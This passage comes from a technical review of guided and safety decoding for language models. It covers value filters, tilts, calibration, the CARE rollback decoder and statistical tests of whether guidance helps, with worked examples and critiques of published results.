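*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that practical settings may violate exchangeability, and the limit can then fail badly. Suppose 90% of the calibration answers are on ordinary topics, where the filter changes 2% of safe answers, and 10% are on sensitive topics, where it changes 32%, for an overall rate of 5%. If half of the safe answers after deployment are on sensitive topics, the rate rises to 17%, although neither the filter nor the base model has changed. A new system prompt or sampling temperature could have a similar effect, because it changes the answers the base model writes. A developer would have to recalibrate on recent prompts to restore the limit.

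### Errors under a threshold and under a tilt

Under a tilt, any error in a token's estimated value relative to the others changes the distribution. A threshold depends only on which side of c the value is on, so an error has no effect unless it moves the value across c, which entirely removes the token or restores it.

In the basketball example, "So" has the value nearest to a threshold of 0.5, at 0.6. The table shows how far errors can move each method's distribution in the worst case. The distance is total variation, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

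| Largest error in any value | Filter, c = 0.5 | Tilt, w = 1 | Tilt, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | at most 0.07 | at most 0.36 |

Einbinder and colleagues prove the formula behind the tilt's figures, tanh(wη/2), where η is the largest error. The smaller error doesn't affect the filter, but the larger one can make it wrongly reject "So" and lose 60% of its distribution, which is worse than either tilt. A filter is therefore more robust than a tilt only if few likely tokens have values near its threshold.

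The tilt also has an advantage over the filter when the probe's errors all go in the same direction. If the probe underestimates every token's value by 0.2, the error cancels when the tilt renormalises, but the filter would reject more tokens. Calibration corrects an error that is the same across all prompts, but not one that affects only certain prompts.

Einbinder and colleagues also compare the average value of the tokens that each method picks. They assume errors that push every estimate towards the threshold c, and possibly past it. The filter does better if M + P < 1, where M is the probability that the filter picks a token whose true value is below c, and P is the probability that the tilt picks one whose true value is above c. The filter also did better in all 20 of their simulated cases.

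But the filter intervenes more strongly than the tilt in this comparison, because it requires every token to reach c, while the tilt only has to reach c on average. In the basketball example with exact values and c = 0.5, the filter's expected score is 0.76 and the tilt's is 0.50. The filter's KL divergence from the base model is 0.69, and the tilt's is 0.04. Part of the filter's advantage therefore comes from intervening more strongly, and would exist even with exact values.

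### Tests on three datasets

The experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets with many harmful requests. The base models were Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B. Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with unguided decoding, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, which approximates a tilt by accepting or rejecting sampled tokens. Every guided method used the same probe, so differences among them come from how each applies its scores.

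The filter's answers were the closest in meaning to the base model's, as measured by comparing numerical representations of the text. For a given level of safety, the filter was about as helpful as the other methods or more helpful on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF answers that were already safe, the other methods lowered safety and helpfulness, while the filter had no significant effect.

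Some of the similarity may come from how the methods sample. The filter keeps the base model's first draw unless it rejects that draw. Controlled Decoding reweights 40 candidates and draws again, so its text can change even where the guidance has almost no effect, much as two unguided runs differ. The filter left many answers word for word the same, while the other methods changed every answer, though a changed answer isn't necessarily worse.

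The rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the target α, as the theory predicts. The next table shows how many answers stayed harmless and how many stayed unchanged as α increased.

| Target rate α | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, unchanged | BeaverTails, harmless | BeaverTails, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.84 | – | 0.86 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 83% | 0.87 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 64% | 0.86 | 69% |
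| 0.45 | 0.94 | 44% | 0.90 | 48% |
| 0.65 | 0.96 | 31% | 0.93 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 13% | 0.95 | 15% |

A strict limit on needless changes left almost no safety gain. On HH-RLHF, raising the share of harmless answers from 0.84 to 0.94 required letting the filter change up to 45% of safe answers. Out of 100 answers, the filter changed about 38 that were already safe, and the result had about ten fewer unsafe answers.

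### The noise test

To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the probe's estimates and compared the filter with Controlled Decoding. A noise level of 1 means the noise has the same standard deviation as the estimates normally have within an answer. The filter's answers were harmless more often than Controlled Decoding's in 14 of 15 settings. The table gives the harmless share for three of the five noise levels.

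| Dataset and method | No noise | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| HH-RLHF, Controlled Decoding | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 0.935 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Controlled Decoding | 0.795 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 0.925 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| BeaverTails, Controlled Decoding | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.870 |

The count of 14 overstates the evidence for robustness. Three of the 15 settings had no added noise, and the filter was already ahead in all three. On PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, the filter's lead was smaller at the highest noise level than without noise, because its accuracy fell while Controlled Decoding's hardly changed. Most of the 15 differences are also smaller than two standard errors.

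Controlled Decoding ran only at a strength of 0.2, which multiplies the probability of a token certain to lead to a safe answer by just 1.22 relative to one certain to lead to an unsafe answer. Einbinder and colleagues chose this strength to approximately match the filter's threshold under their theory, but the filter's target rates of 45% to 85% allow a lot of intervention. The test also measured only harmlessness, so these figures wouldn't show the needless changes that result when noise pushes more safe tokens below the threshold.

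### One model as labeller and judge

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the probe's training data and then judged whether the guided answers were safe. If it mislabels certain unsafe answers as safe, the probe will favour them and the evaluation will count them as safe. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 answers, or 91.4%, after revising its instructions to improve agreement. The disagreement rate of about 9% is roughly as large as the improvement on HH-RLHF at a target rate of 45%. Errors shared by the probe and the evaluation matter less when comparing the guided methods with each other, since they all used the same probe.

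The same model judged helpfulness, under instructions that count a moral refusal or a safe alternative as unhelpful. In one example, a user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The base model offers "some advice" and then discusses planning a heist. The filtered answer uses "tips" instead of "advice" and becomes a guide to collecting jewellery, which is safer but unhelpful under the judge's instructions. Some of the fall in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, from 0.50 at a target rate of 5% to 0.42 at 85%, may therefore come from the filter replacing harmful answers with safe ones.

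### What happens to unsafe answers

The bound limits changes to answers that were already safe. It doesn't guarantee that changing an unsafe answer will improve it. When the values are exact, Einbinder and colleagues also prove that filtering can't lower expected safety and that the probability of a safe ending never falls below c. When the values are estimates, calibration restores the limit on needless changes, but not these two results.

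On HH-RLHF, at a target rate of 5%, the filter changed about 17 of every 100 answers. Safe answers can account for only about four of those, so it must have changed around 13 of the roughly 16 unsafe answers that the base model wrote. Yet the share of harmless answers didn't rise. These are rough numbers from samples of different sizes, but they suggest that the filter found most of the unsafe answers and replaced them with other unsafe answers.

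A low threshold makes it likely that the filter will accept a token that still leads to an unsafe completion. If the threshold c is 0.2, the filter can reject a token with a value of 0.15 and accept one with a value of 0.25, after which the base model will still finish unsafely 75% of the time. A higher threshold would require better tokens, but the filter would also reach the limit on needless changes.

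The filter can also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. In one example, a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail. The base model declines and suggests safe alternatives. The filtered answer starts with the same refusal, then begins to describe what the device contains. Einbinder and colleagues give two more such examples, including one at the strictest target rate of 5%.

### Rewinding instead of rejecting

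A filter has to evaluate each token before the model writes the rest of the sentence. Rollback gives the checker more text to evaluate, but the decoder then has to discard some of what the model has written.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), an early version of this approach, trains the model to write a special reset token after unsafe text and start the answer again. The failed attempt stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer answer, but the user receives only the second attempt.

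Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, a different team from the one behind SIA, leave the base model's weights fixed. Their decoder hides the newest b tokens from the user in a buffer and works as follows:

1. Each time the model has written another b/2 tokens, a guard model reads the question and the whole answer so far.
2. If the guard flags the text as unsafe, the decoder deletes the buffer and returns the model to its state b tokens earlier.
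3. The model fills the buffer again, this time with some form of guidance.
4. The guard checks the new text. After a maximum number of failed attempts, the decoder gives up and continues with the answer.

Because of the last step, CARE can't guarantee a safe answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could refuse instead. The buffer also limits how far back the decoder can go. If harmful text began 60 tokens before the guard flagged it and the buffer holds 40, the user has already seen the first 20.

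### The cost of guiding every token

Hu and colleagues designed CARE after a pilot study that applied contrastive decoding at every token. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the amateur was an uncensored version with a system prompt to ignore moral and legal limits. As the strength of the contrast rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But on questions that the base model had already answered safely, the quality score fell from 64.5 to almost zero. GPT-4o assigned this score by comparing each answer with one of its own.

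The formula probably explains much of the collapse. At a strength of 1, the formula ranks tokens only by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, without the plausibility filter that keeps absurd tokens out. The pilot study is therefore strong evidence against applying this formula to every token, but weaker evidence against guiding every token in general.

### Does rollback preserve quality?

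The main experiment used BeaverTails, with a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five interventions. Hu and colleagues tested contrastive decoding and ARGS with and without rollback. They also introduced introspection, in which the model writes a short criticism of its deleted text, beginning with an apology, and continues from there.

| Method | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, every token | 6.55% | 0.01 |
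| Contrastive, after rollback | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| ARGS, every token | 11.59% | 53.12 |
| ARGS, after rollback | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Rewind and sample again | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Introspection, after rollback | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Rollback avoided most of the quality loss caused by contrastive decoding. A simpler variant rewinds once, after the first alarm, and applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the answer with no further checks. Quality was still 45.41, and harmful answers fell to 3.54%. So most of the quality benefit comes from leaving unflagged answers unchanged, and only about four points come from withdrawing the guidance after each rewritten passage.

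Rewinding without guidance and sampling again at the same settings only reduced harmful answers from 12.28% to 10.06%, so most flagged answers stayed harmful. The text before the buffer had probably already committed the model to a harmful answer. In that case, the value is still low after rewinding, and more attempts from the same point are unlikely to succeed.

Experiments with introspection support this. With a 20-token buffer, allowing more retries stopped helping once the harmful rate reached about 4.5%. Enlarging the buffer, with only one retry, lowered the rate to about 1%, although quality gradually declined. However, the reported delay for that result, 120 tokens, is hard to explain. Hu and colleagues calculate delay as the buffer length multiplied by one plus the number of retries. Since the buffers held at most 60 tokens, the average answer must have had at least one retry, yet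 only about 12% of unguided answers were harmful. The guard may have raised many false alarms, or the description of the settings may be wrong.

Introspection also leaves apologies in the answer, although the paper describes the process as invisible to the user. In one printed response, to a question about finding out where someone lives, the model breaks off three times to apologise and restart.

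### The checker and the final score

The CARE study used the same classifier to trigger rewinding and to measure how many final answers were harmful. The decoder retries until the classifier accepts the text or the attempts run out, so the reported rate mostly counts answers that still failed after the last attempt. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, the classifier flags 120 and misses another 30 that are harmful. If rollback reduces the flagged answers to 45, the reported rate is 4.5%, but the true rate is at least 7.5%. It could be higher if the classifier also misses harm in some of the rewritten passages. The study also covers only one base model and one dataset.

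Code generation allows a cleaner separation between the checks that guide decoding and the tests that score the result. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), the decoder checks a program after each statement for syntax errors, repetition and failures on visible tests, and rewinds if it finds a problem. Hidden tests, which play no part in decoding, score the finished program. The decoder first rewinds to the line with the error, but after two failures at the same place it uses the model's uncertainty to choose another starting point. It also makes continuations that have already failed less likely, so the model doesn't keep writing the same mistake.

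CARE does not limit its false alarm rate, but the calibration used for value filtering could do so if the guard outputs a risk score instead of a yes or no. A developer would run the guard on held-out safe answers, record the highest risk score in each, and set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of those answers would trigger a rewind.

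## Testing whether guidance helps

Calibration can limit how often a guide disturbs a good answer, but it can't show whether the whole system writes better answers than the base model. Rollouts measure the effect of one token at a time, and those effects can interact, so a test of the whole system compares finished answers.

### Three runs on the same prompts

The basic test runs the base model, the guide alone and the guided model on the same prompts, with the same length limit, stopping rule and scoring. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions. This invented table groups the questions by which model answers correctly on its own.

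| Base alone | Guide alone | Questions | Guided model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 300 | 290 |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 150 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 300 | 30 |

The base model and the guide each answer 500 questions correctly, and the guided model answers 600 correctly. The ten-point gain is the net result of 180 repaired answers, which were wrong without guidance, and 80 broken ones, which were right without it. Of the broken answers, 70 are in the second row, where the base model was right and the guide was wrong. A method that separates good guidance from bad should score well in that row, but the average score doesn't show whether it does.

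*IRC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can name what a first-person reminiscence describes only indirectly. Adding worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised accuracy from 35.06% to 41.11%. The model got 400 more answers right but lost 120, about 7% of those it had previously answered correctly. The change was to the prompt, not to decoding, but gains and losses can be counted the same way for both.

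Running the guide alone shows whether the base model contributes anything. In *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), one model passes internal data instead of text to another. On a general-knowledge test, one variant scored 38.32%, which was higher than the receiving model alone (34.91%) but slightly lower than the sharing model alone (38.65%). Larger variants beat both models.

A fair comparison also tests every system on the same mix of prompts. An and colleagues tested whether their method, SWAI, could make a model write toxic or non-toxic text on demand. They report an accuracy of 78.33% for SWAI and 50.25% for prompting alone. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test in which 104 of SWAI's 300 texts were supposed to be toxic, compared with 200 of 400 for prompting. The prompted model almost never wrote toxic text, so it would have scored about 65% on SWAI's mix, which would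 narrow the gap from 28 points to about 13.

### What each control rules out

Guided decoding could beat the base model for reasons other than the rule for choosing interventions. Each extra run in the next table tests a different explanation.

| Extra run | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The base model again, with new random numbers | The repaired and broken answers are sampling noise |
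| Random interventions at the same rate | Intervening less often is enough, whatever the positions |
| Guidance at every token | Choosing positions adds nothing |
| Several strengths for every method | The winner merely had the better setting |
| The same guide with shuffled scores | Any disturbance of this size would help |
| Prompts that need no guidance | The system pushes every answer in one direction |

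Eshraghi and colleagues compared their gates with a random one that steered the same share of tokens. For a tilt, matching the rate may not be enough to make the comparison fair. Suppose the base model is unsure at 200 of an answer's 1,000 tokens, and the tilt changes the token at 30% of those positions and 1% of the others. An entropy gate that opens at those 200 positions changes 60 tokens. A random gate that also opens 200 times changes only about 14, because it mostly opens where the base model is nearly certain. The random gate would have to open at 88% of positions to change 60.

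Hu and colleagues matched SIA's random and entropy gates only by rate, so the entropy gate's better scores may come from selecting better positions or just from selecting more positions where a tilt could have an effect. A second random gate, adjusted to change the same number of tokens as the entropy gate, would distinguish between these explanations.

A gate should also outperform guidance applied at every token, with that guidance set to its best strength. On SWAI's reading-level test, accuracy was 64.67% with a bias of 1.0 and 84.53% with a bias of 1.5, so a method tested only at a poor setting could lose by about 20 points for that reason alone. Developers should choose each method's strength on prompts outside the test set, because picking the best of several test scores inflates the result.

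An and colleagues also tested whether SWAI's table of token scores matters by shuffling the scores among the tokens while keeping the size of the bias and the decoding settings the same. Accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points on reading level and by 25 to 36 on politeness. Using the table for a different class lowered accuracy further. With the advanced table in place of the elementary one, accuracy for elementary texts fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The effect therefore comes from the scores rather than from simply disturbing the decoding. A developer could test a value model in the same way by shuffling its estimates among the candidate tokens at each position.

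Testing on prompts that need no guidance reveals harm that a test set of difficult prompts can't, as the solvable problems did in the study of abstention. The final result should weight these prompts by how common they are in real use. Suppose guidance repairs 60% of bad answers and breaks 4% of good ones. If every answer in the test set would be bad without guidance, the gain is 60 percentage points. But if only 5% of answers in real use are bad, guidance repairs 3 answers per 100 and breaks 3.8, so users are better off without it.

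### Paired tests

When two systems answer the same questions, most answers usually come out the same way, and those questions carry no information about which system is better. McNemar's exact test uses only the questions on which exactly one system is right. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, sets it out in steps:

1. Count the answers that only the first system gets right (b) and those that only the second gets right (c).
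2. Assume that neither system is better. Each of the b + c differences is then equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin.
3. Calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. This is the two-sided p-value.

Suppose guidance raises the number of correct answers from 10 to 15 out of 100. In the most favourable case, it corrects five wrong answers and makes no right answers wrong. The p-value is then the chance that five fair coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If guidance instead corrects eight answers and makes three wrong, the net gain is the same but the p-value is 0.23.

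*Latent Cache Flow* uses a one-sided version, which counts only splits in favour of the new method. The five repairs would then give a p-value of 0.031 and pass. This is a poor choice for guidance, because a one-sided test for improvement can't detect harm.

A system needs a net gain of at least six answers to pass the two-sided test, however many questions the test set has. A rise from 27 to 31 out of 100, which is what BlendIn achieved over nudging for one pair of models, can't pass. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

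√(0.27 × 0.73/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) = 0.064

and the rise of 0.04 would be about 0.6 standard errors. This calculation needs only the two averages, so a reader can apply it to most published tables. It often understates the evidence because it ignores the pairing. Here, though, the best paired result, with four answers repaired and none broken, still gives p = 0.125.

Pairing reduces the required number of questions most when guidance turns few correct answers into wrong ones. The table shows roughly how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in accuracy from 27% to 31%.

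| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, 6% repaired and 2% broken | 380 |
| Paired, 14% repaired and 10% broken | 1,200 |
| Independent samples | 2,000 for each system |

Small test sets make some published gains hard to interpret. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn one fixed bias for each token and add it at every decoding step. On 45 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, which is three more correct answers and gives a p-value of at least 0.25. On 5,000 competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 30.30% to 33.14%. This gain is less than half the size of the first, but it is much better evidence that the bias works because it is about three standard errors, even when the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

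Testing several guidance strengths also raises the chance of a false positive. If guidance has no effect, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one apparent success. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes fitting one statistical model to all the scores, with a separate term for each system and a random term for each question or group of related questions. This keeps the scores paired by question, allows for questions that tend to succeed or fail together, and lets the analyst correct for the number of comparisons.

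### Finding the tokens that guidance changed

A system with no overall effect may have changed hardly any tokens, or it may have repaired as many answers as it broke. Cohen and colleagues examine their bias by calculating the log-probability shift of every token the guided model writes:

Δ_t = ln [P′(y_t) / P(y_t)]

Here y_t is the token written at position t, and P and P′ are the base and guided distributions after the same prefix. Running the base model over the guided text gives P. A shift of 0.69 means guidance doubled the token's probability.

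If guidance adds a bias b_v to the logit of each token v, the shift is

Δ(v) = b_v − ln Σ_u P(u) exp(b_u)

The second term is the same for every token at that position, so a token can have a negative shift even when guidance did not change its logit. In the basketball example, a bias of 1.5 on "So" shifts "So" by +0.78 and shifts "21" and "17" by −0.72 each.

Cohen and colleagues average the shifts for each token in the vocabulary. In the maths answers, 137 tokens had a positive average and 5,602 a negative one. The most strongly promoted tokens included a marker that ends the text. The most strongly suppressed included "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which often begin new material after a solution. This suggests that the bias helps partly by keeping the model from moving on to new material once it has an answer. But some promoted tokens, such as the numbers 453 and 228, are probably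 accidents of the dataset. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a negative average doesn't prove that a token causes wrong answers.

The averages leave out tokens that never appear. If guidance makes a useful token so unlikely that the model stops writing it, the token gets no negative score. Recording both the base model's most likely token at each position and the token written would reveal such losses.

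An and colleagues use ranks instead of probabilities. SWAI adds the same bias to the highest-scoring half of the base model's 100 most likely tokens. They call a biased token in the finished text a decisive promotion if it ranked first only because of the bias, and concordant if it already ranked first without it. In a passage about the Amazon written for beginners, the decisive promotions include "forest", "other" and "also", and in the advanced version they include "exploitation" and "prosperity".

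Under greedy decoding, this split shows exactly where the bias changed the next token. But SWAI samples its tokens, so the bias can affect the output without changing the ranking. In the basketball example, adding a bias of 1.5 to "21" raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.82, yet it counts as concordant because it was already first. The expected score falls from 0.38 to 0.14, because "21" is always wrong and the better openings become less likely. Sampling can also pick a biased token that still ranks second or third, which fits neither category.

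A large shift isn't evidence of a benefit, because the shift depends only on P and P′, and neither contains the final score. In the earlier addition example, the base model gave the right total, "43", a probability of 0.35 and the wrong total, "33", a probability of 0.30. If a confident guide raises "43" to 0.90, the shift is 0.94. If it raises "33" to 0.90 instead, the shift is 1.10, so the harmful change is larger.

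The average shift has the same limitation. The shifts at a position, weighted by the guided probabilities, add up to the KL divergence of P′ from P, which measures how far guidance moved the distribution. For the bias on "So", this is 0.66 × 0.78 − 0.34 × 0.72 ≈ 0.27. The shifts are still useful for finding the positions that guidance altered most. Rollouts from those positions can then show which changes helped.

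### When the judge shares the guide's errors

An answer key can score maths problems, but tone and helpfulness need a judge, usually another model. Let j be the judge's score, q the true quality and r the guide's score. The covariance formula for a tilt gives the effect of slightly more guidance as Cov(j, r) on the judge's score and Cov(q, r) on true quality. The difference, Cov(j − q, r), is positive if the judge tends to overrate the same answers as the guide.

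Suppose the guide's score is true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each has a variance of 1. Quality then improves at a rate of 1 as guidance strength increases from zero. If the guide also judges the answers, the measured rate is 2, so half of the apparent gain is false. If a different judge's errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with the guide's, the measured rate is 1.5. If the judge's errors are independent of the guide's, the measured rate is correct on average, although noisier.

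This can happen when a guide and a judge come from the same series of reward models, as with SIA and its Skywork judge. It can also happen when one model labels the guide's training data and later judges the results, as in the value-filtering study, or when one classifier both triggers and scores the rewinding, as in CARE. Errors unrelated to the guide have a milder effect. If a judge randomly gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 9% of answers, the measured difference between two systems shrinks by 18% but keeps its direction.

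A second judge helps most if it has different weaknesses. On SWAI's reading-level texts, GPT-4o identified the intended level 84.53% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 85.19%. Neither model is related to the guide, which is only a table of word statistics. Three human annotators using the same criteria identified the intended level about 71% of the time. Their percentages fit a sample of 17 texts per level, so the human figure is rough, but it suggests that both models may score somewhat too high. The human figure is still well above the 33% expected by chance, so the steering has a clear effect. The annotators scored only SWAI's texts, so their results can't show how much SWAI gains over prompting.

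When Eshraghi and colleagues steered against toxicity, only their two alignment gates produced answers that both language model judges preferred to unsteered ones at every intervention rate. The judges' agreement makes the result less likely to depend on one model's preferences, though two models can share the same preferences.

### Losses that a single score misses

Guidance usually aims at one property, and answers can score better on a test of that property while getting worse in other ways. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used activation steering to reduce toxicity. When the researchers steered GPT-2 constantly at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly all of its output became incoherent. Incoherent text is rarely toxic, so a toxicity score alone could make this look like a success. Steering only under certain conditions largely preserved fluency. Gemma stayed fluent even under constant steering,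 but one conditional setting noticeably increased its incoherent output.

SWAI reports a smaller drawback on politeness. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 77.20%, compared with 56.70% for prompting, but perplexity rose from 18.58 to 25.92, which usually means less natural text. On reading level, perplexity fell, but the judge's question still covers only part of what makes a text good. For example, the beginners' passage about the Amazon contradicts itself when it explains that rainforests don't exist only in Africa and then adds, "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa."

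Fluency can improve at low guidance strength and then worsen as strength increases. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested diffusion language models with classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between predictions made with and without the instruction. Perplexity was lowest at a strength of 0.5 on all seven tasks. On the sentiment task, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31. At a strength of 4, perplexity across the tasks was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. The share of answers that met the instruction also fell at high strengths on most tasks. The paper attributes this to guidance overshooting on a growing group of prompts, rather than to a slight decline on every prompt. A strength that looks acceptable on average could therefore be far too high for those prompts.

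Si and colleagues evaluated ROSE, a decoding method that penalises tokens the model would favour under a prompt asking for bad behaviour, on several properties. They also tested a safety prompt with decoding unchanged. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Base model | Safety prompt only | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.307 | 0.361 | 0.448 |
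| Quality according to a judge (MT-Bench) | 7.500 | 7.850 | 7.806 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.454 | 0.284 | 0.285 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.837 | 0.739 | 0.686 |
| Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | 0.905 | 0.975 | 0.830 |

ROSE also lost 17 points on general knowledge, which left it close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it refused fewer harmful requests, even though it was designed for safety. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and adopt ROSE. Si and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind usually have little effect on usefulness. That is true of DoLa, which contrasts a model's later layers with its earlier ones and barely changed the knowledge score, but not of ROSE on this model.

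The middle column shows that the safety prompt alone lowered the knowledge score by almost exactly as much as ROSE did. The two were also within 0.003 of each other on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. ROSE uses prompts of its own, so they may account for most of the loss on these three models, with little added by the change to decoding. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the prompt lowered the score from 0.638 to 0.557 and ROSE lowered it to 0.488, so the decoding change probably did harm there as well. Any method that guides with prompts needs to be compared with the base model using the same prompt and ordinary decoding.
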